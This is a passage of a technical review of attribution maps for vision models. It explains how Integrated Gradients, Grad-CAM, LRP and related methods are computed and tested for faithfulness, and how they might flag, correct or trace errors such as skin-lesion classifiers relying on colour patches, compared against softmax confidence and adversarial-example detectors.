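# Using attribution scores to correct, check and trace the predictions of vision models

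## What attribution scores are and how far they describe a model

An attribution score is a number that represents how much one part of an input, or one feature inside a neural network, contributed to one output of that network. In an image model, the parts are usually pixels or small regions. The scores form an attribution map when laid out over the image, and most software draws this map as a heatmap. Most work on attribution scores aims to explain predictions to people, but Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) already suggested in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a doctor who can see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis can also use this information to allow for the model's weaknesses.

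Skin-cancer detection shows why that might matter. In photographs of skin lesions, band-aids appear mostly beside benign lesions, so models learn to associate a band-aid with a benign lesion. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, call this a well-known example of its kind. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, measured a similar failure using images from ISIC, a large public collection. Coloured elliptical patches, which they describe as colour calibration charts, appear in 46% of the 19,298 benign images they retrieved and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained VGG16, a standard image network, on these images and then pasted patches beside the lesions in malignant test images. The network then classified as benign 69.5% of the malignant images it had previously got right.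 Its sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it catches, fell from 0.886 to 0.191.

Networks newer than VGG16 fail in the same way. *S²COPE* (2026), which trains a small classifier on top of a frozen vision-language model, reports an error rate of 74.9% on the same kind of test before any repair. Networks can also learn a partial bias in the data. According to *Interpretations are useful* (2019), rulers appear in very roughly 13% of the cancerous ISIC images and 5% of the benign ones, because doctors like to show the size of a lesion they believe to be cancer, and networks learned to use this difference.

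An operator running such a model could use attribution scores for its predictions in three ways. If the map for a prediction highlights a sticker, she could flag the prediction and send the picture to a dermatologist. She could correct the prediction by working out what the model would have predicted without the sticker. Or she could trace the prediction to the training images from which the model learned the association, or to the parts of the network that carry it.

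### Some terms

A classifier gives one label to an image. A segmenter gives a label to every pixel, and so could draw the outline of the lesion. Either kind of model first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Softmax confidence is the probability a model assigns to the class it predicts. It requires no extra computation, so it is a baseline for any warning signal built from attribution scores.

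The coloured patch is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. It is also an artifact, because it is a foreign object in the image. A malignant lesion next to a coloured patch was an out-of-distribution input for the VGG16 classifier, meaning that the training data contained no inputs of that kind. Nauta and colleagues remark on how confident the classifier was in its wrong answer, which is worrying because predictions with high softmax confidence are usually accepted.

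Researchers mostly compare warning signals using the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a reliability score, a number meant to be lower when the prediction is wrong, is 0.2 and 0.6 for two wrong predictions and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for three correct ones. The correct prediction has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, and it depends only on the order of the scores.

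### A model small enough to check by hand

Take a linear model with two features. *Lesion* equals 1 when the lesion has a benign-looking pattern, *marker* equals 1 when there is a coloured patch in the picture, and the logit for "benign" is

$$z = 0.5 \times \text{lesion} + 2.0 \times \text{marker} - 1.$$

A logit above zero means benign. With both features equal to 1, the logit is 1.5. The attributions are 0.5 for the lesion and 2.0 for the marker. They sum to 2.5, the difference between the output for this picture and the output for an empty one (−1). Removing the marker lowers the logit to −0.5, which changes the predicted class to malignant.

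If the logit for "malignant" stays fixed at zero, softmax gives the original picture a confidence of 0.82. The attributions show that four fifths of the evidence for "benign" comes from a sticker, which can't be seen from the confidence alone. They also show how to correct the prediction (by subtracting 2.0) and where to look for the cause (the weight on the marker).

For a linear model, then, all three uses work perfectly. Deep networks are not linear, and most of what follows comes from that.

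### Four ways to compute the scores

**Gradient times input** is the shortest recipe. Run the image through the network to get the logit $S_c$ of class $c$, run one backward pass to get the derivative of that logit with respect to every input feature, and multiply each derivative by the value of its feature:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Someone who wants to know what produced a particular prediction needs to multiply each derivative by its input. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments that grow into a total capital of $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar can compare the derivatives, 1.05 and 10. But if she had put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the first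 would account for 105,000 dollars of the total and the second for 10,000.

Scores based on derivatives can miss an input's effect when the function saturates. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, entirely because of $x$. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the derivative is zero and $x$ gets a score of zero.

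**Integrated Gradients** is their remedy. Choose a baseline $x'$ that stands for an absent input, usually a black image. Blend the baseline into the real image in small steps, compute the gradient at every step, average, and multiply by the difference between image and baseline:

$$R_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the full credit of 1. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per image. With a black baseline, the first factor, $x_i - x_i'$, is zero for any black pixel, so that pixel gets a score of exactly zero however the network uses it. This is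 a problem when the object of interest is a dark mole.

**Grad-CAM**, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gives up on single pixels and works in the last convolutional layer. Such a layer consists of feature maps, or channels: small grids $A^k$ that record where in the image a certain pattern occurs. The procedure takes the class score $y^c$ before the softmax, computes its gradient with respect to every cell of every grid, and averages over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get one weight per channel. It then adds up the grids with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

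$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

For VGG16, Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, which is fine enough to locate a sticker but not a hair. Because the ReLU discards evidence against the class, the values do not add up to the logit or any other particular quantity, so subtracting a region's Grad-CAM value from a prediction does not give a meaningful result.

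**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts at the output and hands the score back through the network layer by layer. The target neuron begins with relevance equal to its own output, and all other output neurons begin with zero. Each neuron $j$ then distributes its relevance $r_j$ among the neurons $i$ below it, in proportion to what each of them fed into it. Write $a_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ for the weight of its connection to neuron $j$, and $s_j$ for everything that neuron $j$ receives, its bias included. One widely used rule, the $\epsilon$-rule, then reads

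$$r_i = \sum_j r_j \, \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{s_j \pm \epsilon},$$

where the small number $\epsilon$ takes the same sign as $s_j$ and prevents division by zero. In the two-feature model the output relevance of 1.5 splits into 0.5 for the lesion, 2.0 for the marker and −1 for the bias.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function with different wiring. Ancona and colleagues later proved that this rule, with biases keeping their share, equals gradient times input when all the network's non-linearities are ReLUs. Gradients do not depend on wiring, so the objection does not apply in that case, but the scores again fail to account for saturation.

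A small change to the two-feature model shows how the methods differ. The output becomes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \text{lesion} - \text{marker})$, so either feature alone is enough for the full output of 1. The last row of the table shows occlusion, the oldest and simplest method, which sets one feature to zero, runs the model again and records the drop in output.

| Method | Linear model (lesion / marker) | Saturated model (lesion / marker) |
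|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.5 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 / 2.0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| LRP with the rule above | 0.5 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 0.5 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 |

The methods agree in the first column because they coincide on linear models, as Ancona and colleagues proved. The second column contains no calculation errors. Removing the marker alone doesn't change the model's output, while removing both features lowers the output by a full point, and one number per feature cannot express both facts.

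### From pixels to concepts

LRP passes through every layer on its way down, so it leaves a relevance value at every neuron, and this opens a second use for the same computation. In a convolutional layer, channel $k$ has a relevance $r_{k,ij}$ at each position. Summing over positions,

$$R_k = \sum_{i,j} r_{k,ij},$$

gives one number per channel, and the list $(R_1, \dots, R_m)$ is a vector of concept relevances for this prediction. It no longer tells where in the picture the evidence was, only what kind of evidence it was and how much it counted. The two-feature model can stand for such a layer with two channels. Its activations are (1, 1) and its concept relevances are (0.5, 2.0), so the activations show that lesion and marker are both present, and the relevances show which of them carried the prediction.

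The entries can be called "concepts" only loosely. Pahde and colleagues point out that several neurons may represent the same concept, and that one neuron may react to several unrelated things. Researchers interpret a channel by collecting the images on which it is most active or, better for the present purpose, those on which it is most relevant to a given class. Some researchers replace single neurons with concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that each represent one concept.

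A network can carry information about a concept without using it in its predictions, and a score meant for correction or tracing has to distinguish the two. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-lesion classifier on images free of a certain microscope artifact, so it could not have learned to rely on the artifact. They then audited it on image sets in which they had added the artifact to increasing shares of the melanomas. A linear probe, a simple model that predicts a concept from a layer's activations, still assigned the artifact up to 12% of the total importance, and the scores from concept activation vectors also stayed high. The group's own method, which splits a layer's variance among all the concepts at once, kept the artifact below 1% in the last two layers. They designed both the test and the method that did best on it, so the margin may be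 smaller in other researchers' tests, but the probe's false positives are hard to dispute.

### Testing whether a map is faithful

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model used to make its prediction. Nobody has ground truth for this in a real network, so researchers test it indirectly.

Checking whether a map falls on the object is a poor test of whether it is faithful to the model, because context can be part of the evidence, as Sundararajan and colleagues noted. The problem is worse for spurious features. A faithful map of the VGG16 classifier should fall on the coloured patch, well away from the lesion, so this test would penalise it. Ancona and colleagues similarly object that judging maps by eye favours those that match human expectations.

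The deletion test avoids this by asking the model. In the form that Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, describe, it sets pixels to zero one after another, beginning with those of the highest attribution, and tracks the probability of the class. If the scores are right, the probability should collapse early. The insertion test runs the other way and adds the highest-scoring pixels to an empty image. A more general version picks many random sets of pixels and correlates the summed attribution of each set with the drop in output when that set disappears. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, write this measure, fidelity, as

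$$\mu_F = \mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} g(x)_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{[S = \text{baseline}]})\Big),$$

where $g(x)_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $S$ runs over sets of a fixed size.

The number of pixels removed in a deletion test affects which attribution method does better. When Ancona and colleagues ran the test on a handwritten zero, the ranking from occlusion made the output fall faster over roughly the first 20 pixels, but after that the ranking from Integrated Gradients lowered it more. This is because occlusion scores each pixel in isolation, whereas Integrated Gradients captures what many pixels do together. Ancona and colleagues also proved that none of the methods they studied can match the output drop for sets of every size unless the model behaves linearly.

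A deeper objection is that the test produces out-of-distribution images, such as a photograph with a few hundred pixels blacked out. The output may fall because the network has lost its evidence or because the image is unlike those it was trained on, and Sundararajan and colleagues saw no way to separate the two. They reported that every empirical test they could think of mixed up artifacts of the altered image, faults of the model and faults of the attribution method.

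The skin-lesion experiment shows how large this effect can be. Nauta and colleagues also trained a second classifier on images in which an inpainting model, a network that fills in missing regions, had painted skin over every coloured patch. This classifier therefore could not learn to link patches with benign lesions. Yet when they pasted patches into malignant images, 33.5% of its correct answers still flipped, and its sensitivity fell from 0.839 to 0.512. Painting artificial skin over the same spots caused no comparable drop, so the patches had not simply hidden something important. They suggest that the patches were out-of-distribution for this classifier. Subtracting 33.5% from the first classifier's 69.5% would not isolate the effect of the shortcut, because the first classifier had seen patches in training. But anyone who ran only the insertion test on the second classifier would have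 wrongly concluded that it had learned the shortcut.

Filling the gap with plausible content helps. Inpainting skin in random places lowered the first classifier's sensitivity only from 0.902 to 0.870. Painting over the patches in benign images shifted the predictions for 99.7% of those images towards malignant and lowered specificity, the share of benign lesions that the model recognises as benign, from 0.999 to 0.788. This is much clearer evidence that the model relies on the patches than the insertion result, but the method requires knowing in advance which region to paint over. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) instead blends patches into melanoma images gradually and tracks the model's output. The output changed most in models trained with patches in half of their benign images. Models trained without patches ignored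 them in that experiment, unlike the retrained VGG16, but it used only ten melanoma images with five patches each.

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that needs no altered images. It replaces a trained network's weights with random ones step by step and recomputes the map each time. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that reflects learning should lose its structure. For many methods it did not. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) summarises the result, saying that the maps went on highlighting edges in the picture, much as a simple edge detector would. The formulas suggest one possible reason. Gradient times input contains the image as a factor, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a smoothing filter independent of the model, so some of the picture's outline may survive whatever the weights are. A method that fails the randomization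 test is unsuitable for any use that depends on faithfulness, but passing is only weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map can respond to the weights and still misrepresent them.

### Why different methods disagree

Integrated Gradients has the strongest claim to be provably the right method. If it were, these tests would matter less. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that among methods that add up gradients along a single path from baseline to image, only the one using a straight line always gives equal scores to features with equal roles. Others have since derived the same method from different sets of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) acknowledges that this agreement strengthens the case, but points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

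Integrated Gradients and the Shapley–Shubik method both satisfy the axioms if averages over several paths are allowed, but they can give different scores. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, with both baselines at zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the feature that limits the output. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the features on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either method somewhat subjective.

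Before the operator can say that the patch contributed 2.0, she has to specify what the image is compared with and the route between the two. Two methods that make these choices differently can produce different maps, and both may describe the model correctly.

### Noise, settings and tampering

Some disagreement can't be justified this way. Bansal and colleagues tested seven methods on 1,735 images, varying only the settings that users normally leave alone. LIME, which blanks out random groups of regions and records the output, gave a different map when only the random seed changed. With sliding-patch occlusion, the region of positive evidence grew with the patch size. The results of a method that searches for the smallest blur that destroys the prediction depended heavily on the blur radius. Averages over all the images hid most of this variation, which is a problem for anyone who picks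 a method by its average score and then acts on single predictions.

Gradient-based methods may also give drastically different maps for two images that look alike, as Gan and colleagues recount, and researchers long counted this against the methods. But the instability comes partly from the network. When Bansal and colleagues added noise to images, gradient maps stayed about 36 times as similar, by rank correlation, for networks given adversarial training (training that makes a network ignore tiny hostile changes) as for ordinary networks. The adversarially trained networks were much less accurate, however. In one pair, the adversarially trained network scored 56% on ImageNet and the ordinary one scored 76%.

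Kiourti and colleagues argue that the usual stability tests measure the wrong thing. In one of their examples, uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and at 0.06 it misclassified 85%. If the model processes the noisy image differently, a faithful map should change too. They therefore propose comparing maps only between images that are close to each other and have nearly the same logit for the predicted class, and they train a generative network for each test image to produce such neighbours. This seems right for grading attribution methods. The distinction is less useful to an operator, because an unstable map is a poor basis for a correction whether the instability comes from the model or the attribution method, and a network that relies on different features under faint noise should probably be flagged anyway.

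Deliberate manipulation is harder to dismiss. An attacker can add noise that no human would notice and turn a prediction's map into almost anything without changing the prediction. Gan and colleagues show this with a picture of an abacus, where the manipulated LRP map has nothing to do with the abacus. An attacker can also change the prediction while keeping the map looking normal, which is worse for anyone who uses maps to detect problems.

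Gan and colleagues defend attribution maps against attack with a statistical test. They add random noise to the image many times, compute a map for each copy, and count how many of each pixel's scores exceed a threshold. If a pixel's median score were at or below the threshold, each copy would have at most an even chance of exceeding it. With ten copies, all ten would then exceed it less than once in a thousand times. Pixels that pass are significantly important at the chosen level, and averaging the scores near the median gives a steadier map. They report that this recovers plausible maps even against attackers who know about the defence. The defence multiplies the computation by the number of copies, and it makes the scores steadier but not more accurate. If the underlying method only detects edges, the steadier map will still show only edges.

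### What flagging, correcting and tracing require

How much all of this matters depends on what the operator wants to do.

A flag relies on a statistical tendency for its number to be lower when the prediction is wrong, which the AUROC measures. The map behind the number could fail every faithfulness test above and the flag might still work, for instance because maps tend to be scattered on blurry pictures, which the classifier also tends to get wrong. The flag must be repeatable, though, because a prediction that passes with one random seed and fails with the next has not really been checked. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, writing mostly about language models, set the same standard for detecting faulty reasoning behind answers that look fine. A flag must also be worth the effort. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability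 Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge interpretability methods by the actions they make possible and to compare them with a simple baseline, which here is softmax confidence.

Correcting a prediction requires much more of the scores, because it takes their size literally. In the linear model, subtracting the marker's 2.0 from the logit gives −0.5, exactly what the model outputs without the marker. In the saturated model, subtracting the marker's 0.5 from an output of 1 leaves 0.5, but the model still outputs 1 without the marker. Integrated Gradients computed the 0.5 correctly, but the operator was wrong to treat it as the effect of removing the marker. Lee and colleagues hold that interpretability can repair a model only through claims that an intervention could prove false. A correction at least makes such a claim, since removing the feature and running the model again should give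 the output calculated from the scores. That check is worth making every time, provided that removing the feature doesn't produce an image unlike anything in the training data.

Tracing also needs faithful scores, and the operator has fewer chances to notice when they are unfaithful. If a map wrongly attributes a misdiagnosis to the coloured patch, she will search the training set for pictures with patches, and in ISIC she will find thousands. Similarly, the network contains a channel that responds to patches whether or not that channel influenced this prediction. The score therefore has to identify what the model used before the search begins, because the search will nearly always find something that matches.

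## Flagging doubtful predictions from a single attribution map

Attribution maps are worth using as a warning signal only if they catch errors that softmax confidence misses, or catch the same errors with fewer false alarms. They also take more compute, since most need at least one backward pass per image and some need thousands of forward passes.

### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, the model answers only when a reliability score reaches a threshold, and a person handles the remaining images. Coverage is the share of images the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The five predictions from the AUROC example had scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 when correct and 0.6 and 0.2 when wrong. Different thresholds give these results:

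| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the risk, because the dermatologist receives a correct prediction while a wrong one goes through.

In practice, the threshold often depends on how many images people have time to review. Two reliability scores should therefore be compared at the same number of flagged images. Flagging 300 images will nearly always catch more errors than flagging 30, and even flagging a random 10% of the images catches 10% of the errors on average. If a paper reports two scores only at different numbers of flags, a reader can at least compare the share of flagged predictions that are wrong. This comparison still favours the score that flags fewer images, because a good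 score ranks the most likely errors first.

Researchers who compare methods without a particular clinic in mind average over all thresholds. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommended AURC, the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Unlike AUROC, AURC also accounts for the classifier's accuracy. This matters because some methods change the classifier, and a change that adds easy-to-spot errors would improve the AUROC while making the system worse.

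Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. At low coverage the model answers few images, so one error among them is a large fraction. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, AURC preferred one method to another that had both higher accuracy and a better ranking. A few very confident errors caused this, and the images behind them were ambiguous or had the wrong label. The group's alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of unflagged errors by all images instead of by the answered ones, and then averages over coverage. For simple right-or-wrong errors it equals

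$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot \text{acc} \cdot (1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2,$$

where acc is the classifier's accuracy. In the five-prediction example, the accuracy is 0.6 and the AUROC is 5/6, which gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. Averaged over all thresholds, 12% of the images would be wrong and unflagged. A perfect ranking would give 8% and a random one 20%.

Flagging nearly every prediction gives a low rate of unflagged errors. In a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl on safety arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) therefore pair the share of inputs that a model gets confidently wrong with the share it gets confidently right. If a vehicle stops whenever its vision model is unsure, always stopping would bring both shares to zero.

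### How hard softmax confidence is to beat

Softmax confidence has a reputation for being too high, but it can still be a useful warning signal because flagging depends only on the order of the scores. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) illustrates this with two simulated models that make the same predictions. The first model's confidence equals its true chance of being right. The second model's confidence is 0.9 plus a tenth of that chance, so it is never below 0.9. The second model is badly miscalibrated, yet both have an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors.

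They then compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. The more elaborate scores included the average of several separately trained networks, a second network trained to predict when the first would fail, and TrustScore, which compares an image's distance from training images of the predicted class with its distance from those of other classes. None consistently beat softmax confidence. Averaging several networks made the classifiers more accurate but did not reliably improve the ranking of the remaining errors. TrustScore did well on some datasets but much worse than softmax on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's internal features separated the classes less cleanly.

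Softmax confidence did not do especially well either. Bernhardt and colleagues report that its AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but when they set the threshold to wrongly flag a fifth of the correct predictions, it still missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

In all but one dataset, their test images came from the same kinds of sources as the training images. Jaeger and colleagues tested what happens when the images change, using corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes, on datasets ranging from tissue slides to wildlife cameras. Softmax confidence, sometimes averaged over repeated runs with random neurons switched off, was best or close to best everywhere except on new classes. Three methods designed to detect errors did not reliably beat simple baselines, even on the data they were proposed for.

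Rounding error puts softmax confidence at a disadvantage in many comparisons. When one logit is much larger than the others, a computer rounds the resulting probability to exactly 1, so all predictions rounded this way have the same confidence. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened to 82% of a vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10 at the usual 32-bit precision. Computing the softmax at 64-bit precision raised the AUROC of softmax confidence for detecting errors from about 0.86 to 0.95. If an attribution score beats 32-bit softmax confidence on an accurate network, this rounding error may be the reason.

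The 2022 ranking used AURC, and when Traub and colleagues repeated the comparison with AUGRC, the three best methods changed on five of the six datasets. But the general finding has held up. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared softmax confidence with 18 existing alternatives on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Of the three networks for which they report AUGRC, no existing alternative beat softmax on the first, and only one beat it on the other two, by at most 0.0002. None of the three benchmarks included an attribution score, so they don't show how attribution scores compare with softmax confidence.

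### What adds to softmax confidence

Shin and Kim also asked which information an operator could combine with softmax confidence to improve it. Just before its last layer, their main network describes each image with 768 numbers. Softmax confidence reduces these to one number, so to a first approximation, small changes in the features affect it along only one direction. Some of the information in the other 767 directions might help to detect errors.

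Their method, CANARY, uses this information in four steps:

1. It collects the features of all correctly classified training images, finds the 512 directions in which they vary most, and removes those directions. What remains of an image's features is its residual.
2. For a new image, it measures the distance from the residual to its hundredth-nearest neighbour among the training images of the predicted class.
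3. It turns this distance into a percentile $s_r$, which is low when the image is unusual compared with correctly classified validation images. It turns the softmax confidence into a percentile $s_m$ in the same way.
4. It combines them as $S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r$, with a weight $w$ tuned on ordinary validation images.

Suppose an image has a middling confidence, $s_m = 0.4$, but a very unusual residual, $s_r = 0.02$. With $w = 0.7$, the combined score is about −1.8, compared with about −0.85 for an ordinary residual of $s_r = 0.5$, so the unusual residual makes a flag more likely.

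CANARY's gains over softmax confidence are reliable but small. Shin and Kim tested five networks on 77 altered or unusual image sets each, and CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations by their main measure, an accuracy-corrected version of AURC. CANARY adds less when softmax confidence already ranks errors well. The average AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.841 for the network with the weakest softmax ranking and from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for their main network. The first gain means that about one more pair of correct and incorrect predictions in a hundred is ordered correctly, and the second means fewer than one more in a thousand.

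CANARY uses distance from training images to measure how unusual an image's features are. It is not an attribution method, because it doesn't measure how much each feature contributed to the prediction. When Shin and Kim used the distance on its own, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all training images improved the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the distance with softmax confidence, the improvement shrank to about 0.2 points, because softmax already contained most of the same information. An attribution score with a good AUROC may also add almost nothing to softmax, so a useful test has to measure the gain over softmax alone.

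Attribution might also catch errors that CANARY misses. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect a wrong prediction when the image looks typical of the wrong class. A malignant lesion beside a coloured patch may be such a case, because so many benign training images contain patches. The image's features could closely resemble those of a benign image, but an attribution map could still show that the patch had determined the prediction.

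### Removing features in proportion to their attribution

Attribution-based confidence, which Jha and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests how easily a prediction changes when its main evidence changes. The method makes many copies of an image and changes some features in each at random, choosing those with high attributions more often. The score is the share of copies for which the model still predicts the original label.

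In the linear model with a lesion and a marker, the attributions were 0.5 and 2.0, so suppose each copy loses the lesion with a probability of one fifth and the marker with a probability of four fifths. The model predicts "benign" only when the marker is present, so it keeps that label in 20% of the copies. A threshold of one half would therefore flag the picture, even though the softmax confidence was 0.82.

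The score is again 20% if the two weights are swapped, so that the lesion contributes 2.0 and the marker 0.5. The operator gets the same warning even though the model now relies mostly on the lesion, as it should. In the saturated model, where either feature is enough, Integrated Gradients gives 0.5 to each. If each feature disappears from half the copies, both disappear from a quarter of them, so the score is 75%.

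So the score measures how much evidence a prediction has beyond what it needs. This may well be related to correctness, since a picture with several independent signs of a benign lesion is probably easier to classify than one with a single sign. But the score does not depend on whether the evidence is valid. Two spurious features would raise it if each were enough to support the prediction alone, and a clear photograph whose only evidence is the lesion could get a low score. An operator would still have to look at the map to check whether a prediction relied on a sticker.

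The procedure has two practical problems. First, as in the deletion test, the altered copies may be out-of-distribution. Second, the score is random. With 100 copies and a true value of 50%, its standard error is 5 percentage points, so an image close to the threshold could pass on one run and fail on the next. Using 1,000 copies reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points but takes ten times as much computation.

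Bloomfield and colleagues describe attribution-based confidence as the probability that a prediction is correct. The linear model gives reason for caution about that interpretation, because the calculation doesn't use the true label. An operator could estimate the probability by checking how often labelled predictions with a given score are correct, but softmax confidence can be calibrated in the same way. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that confidence measures computed from the existing model are unlikely to be enough on their own, partly because one fault can affect both the prediction and the measure. This warning applies to every attribution score, since the map is computed from the same weights as the prediction.

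### The spread of attributions under attack

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly, often invisibly, to make the model predict the wrong class. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, noticed that such changes also alter the attribution map. They compute the map by leaving out one feature at a time: $x_{(i)}$ is the image with feature $i$ set to zero, and the attribution is the resulting drop in the probability of the predicted class $c$,

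$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c.$$

This is occlusion applied to single pixel values, measuring the drop in probability instead of the logit. These drops are mostly close to zero in a normal image and vary more in an adversarial one. Yang and colleagues suggest that attacks tend to push images into an unstable region where many small changes affect the result.

They flag an image when the interquartile range of its attributions, the 75th percentile minus the 25th, exceeds a threshold. This range ignores the most extreme attributions, so a few very influential pixels can't trigger the flag.

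In this simple form, the score probably repeats some of the information in softmax confidence. In a two-class model, a small change in the difference between the logits changes the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. That factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, so pixels with the same effects on the logits would produce a spread about 25 times as large at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.99$. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that the simple score works on adversarial images near the decision boundary but fails, like earlier detectors, when attacks vary in confidence.

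ML-LOO, the full method, records how leaving out each feature changes neurons in the intermediate layers as well as the output. This requires no additional runs of the model. ML-LOO then computes the spread of attributions for each neuron, and a logistic regression trained on normal and adversarial images learns how to weight these spreads. The idea is that an adversarial image starts out close to the original and its representation moves away layer by layer, so the middle layers may still show signs of uncertainty when the output is confident.

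Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO on handwritten digits and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using six kinds of attack. For each attack, they made 2,000 adversarial images from test images that the model had classified correctly, then used half to train the detectors and half to test them. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of normal images, ML-LOO detected over 95% of the adversarial images from most attacks.

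A harder test varied the confidence of the adversarial images, using an attack by Carlini and Wagner that lets the attacker control it. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10. All the detectors were trained on images of mixed confidence. The three competing detectors examine the network's hidden activations in other ways.

| Detector | Low-confidence attack | Mixed | High-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
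| ML-LOO | 0.711 | 0.840 | 0.988 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.641 | 0.640 | 0.966 |
| Kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.829 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | 0.445 | 0.649 | 0.816 |

ML-LOO did best in every column. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 94% of the high-confidence adversarial images, 42% of the mixed ones and 21% of the low-confidence ones. It detected the high-confidence attacks most easily, perhaps because they have to change the internal activations more.

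At these rates, checking the flagged images would take a lot of work where attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker has altered 100 of 100,000 images and the attacks have mixed confidence. ML-LOO would catch 42 of them but also flag about 5,000 normal images, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. ML-LOO would also be slow on larger photographs, because it runs the model once for each colour value of each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these values, while a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528.

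The main limitation for an operator is that these experiments cover attacks, not ordinary mistakes. The model had classified all the normal images correctly, so the AUROC does not show whether the spread of attributions is larger when a model mistakes a melanoma for a mole. The six attacks also target only the classifier, and an attacker who knows about ML-LOO could try to keep the spread low as well.

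### Abnormal attributions and unfamiliar images

GAIA, a method from 2023, uses abnormal attributions as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution. This is plausible because a network shown a kind of object it has never learned may combine its features in ways that leave an unusual pattern in the attribution map. Whether detecting such inputs helps an operator depends on how often the model gets them wrong.

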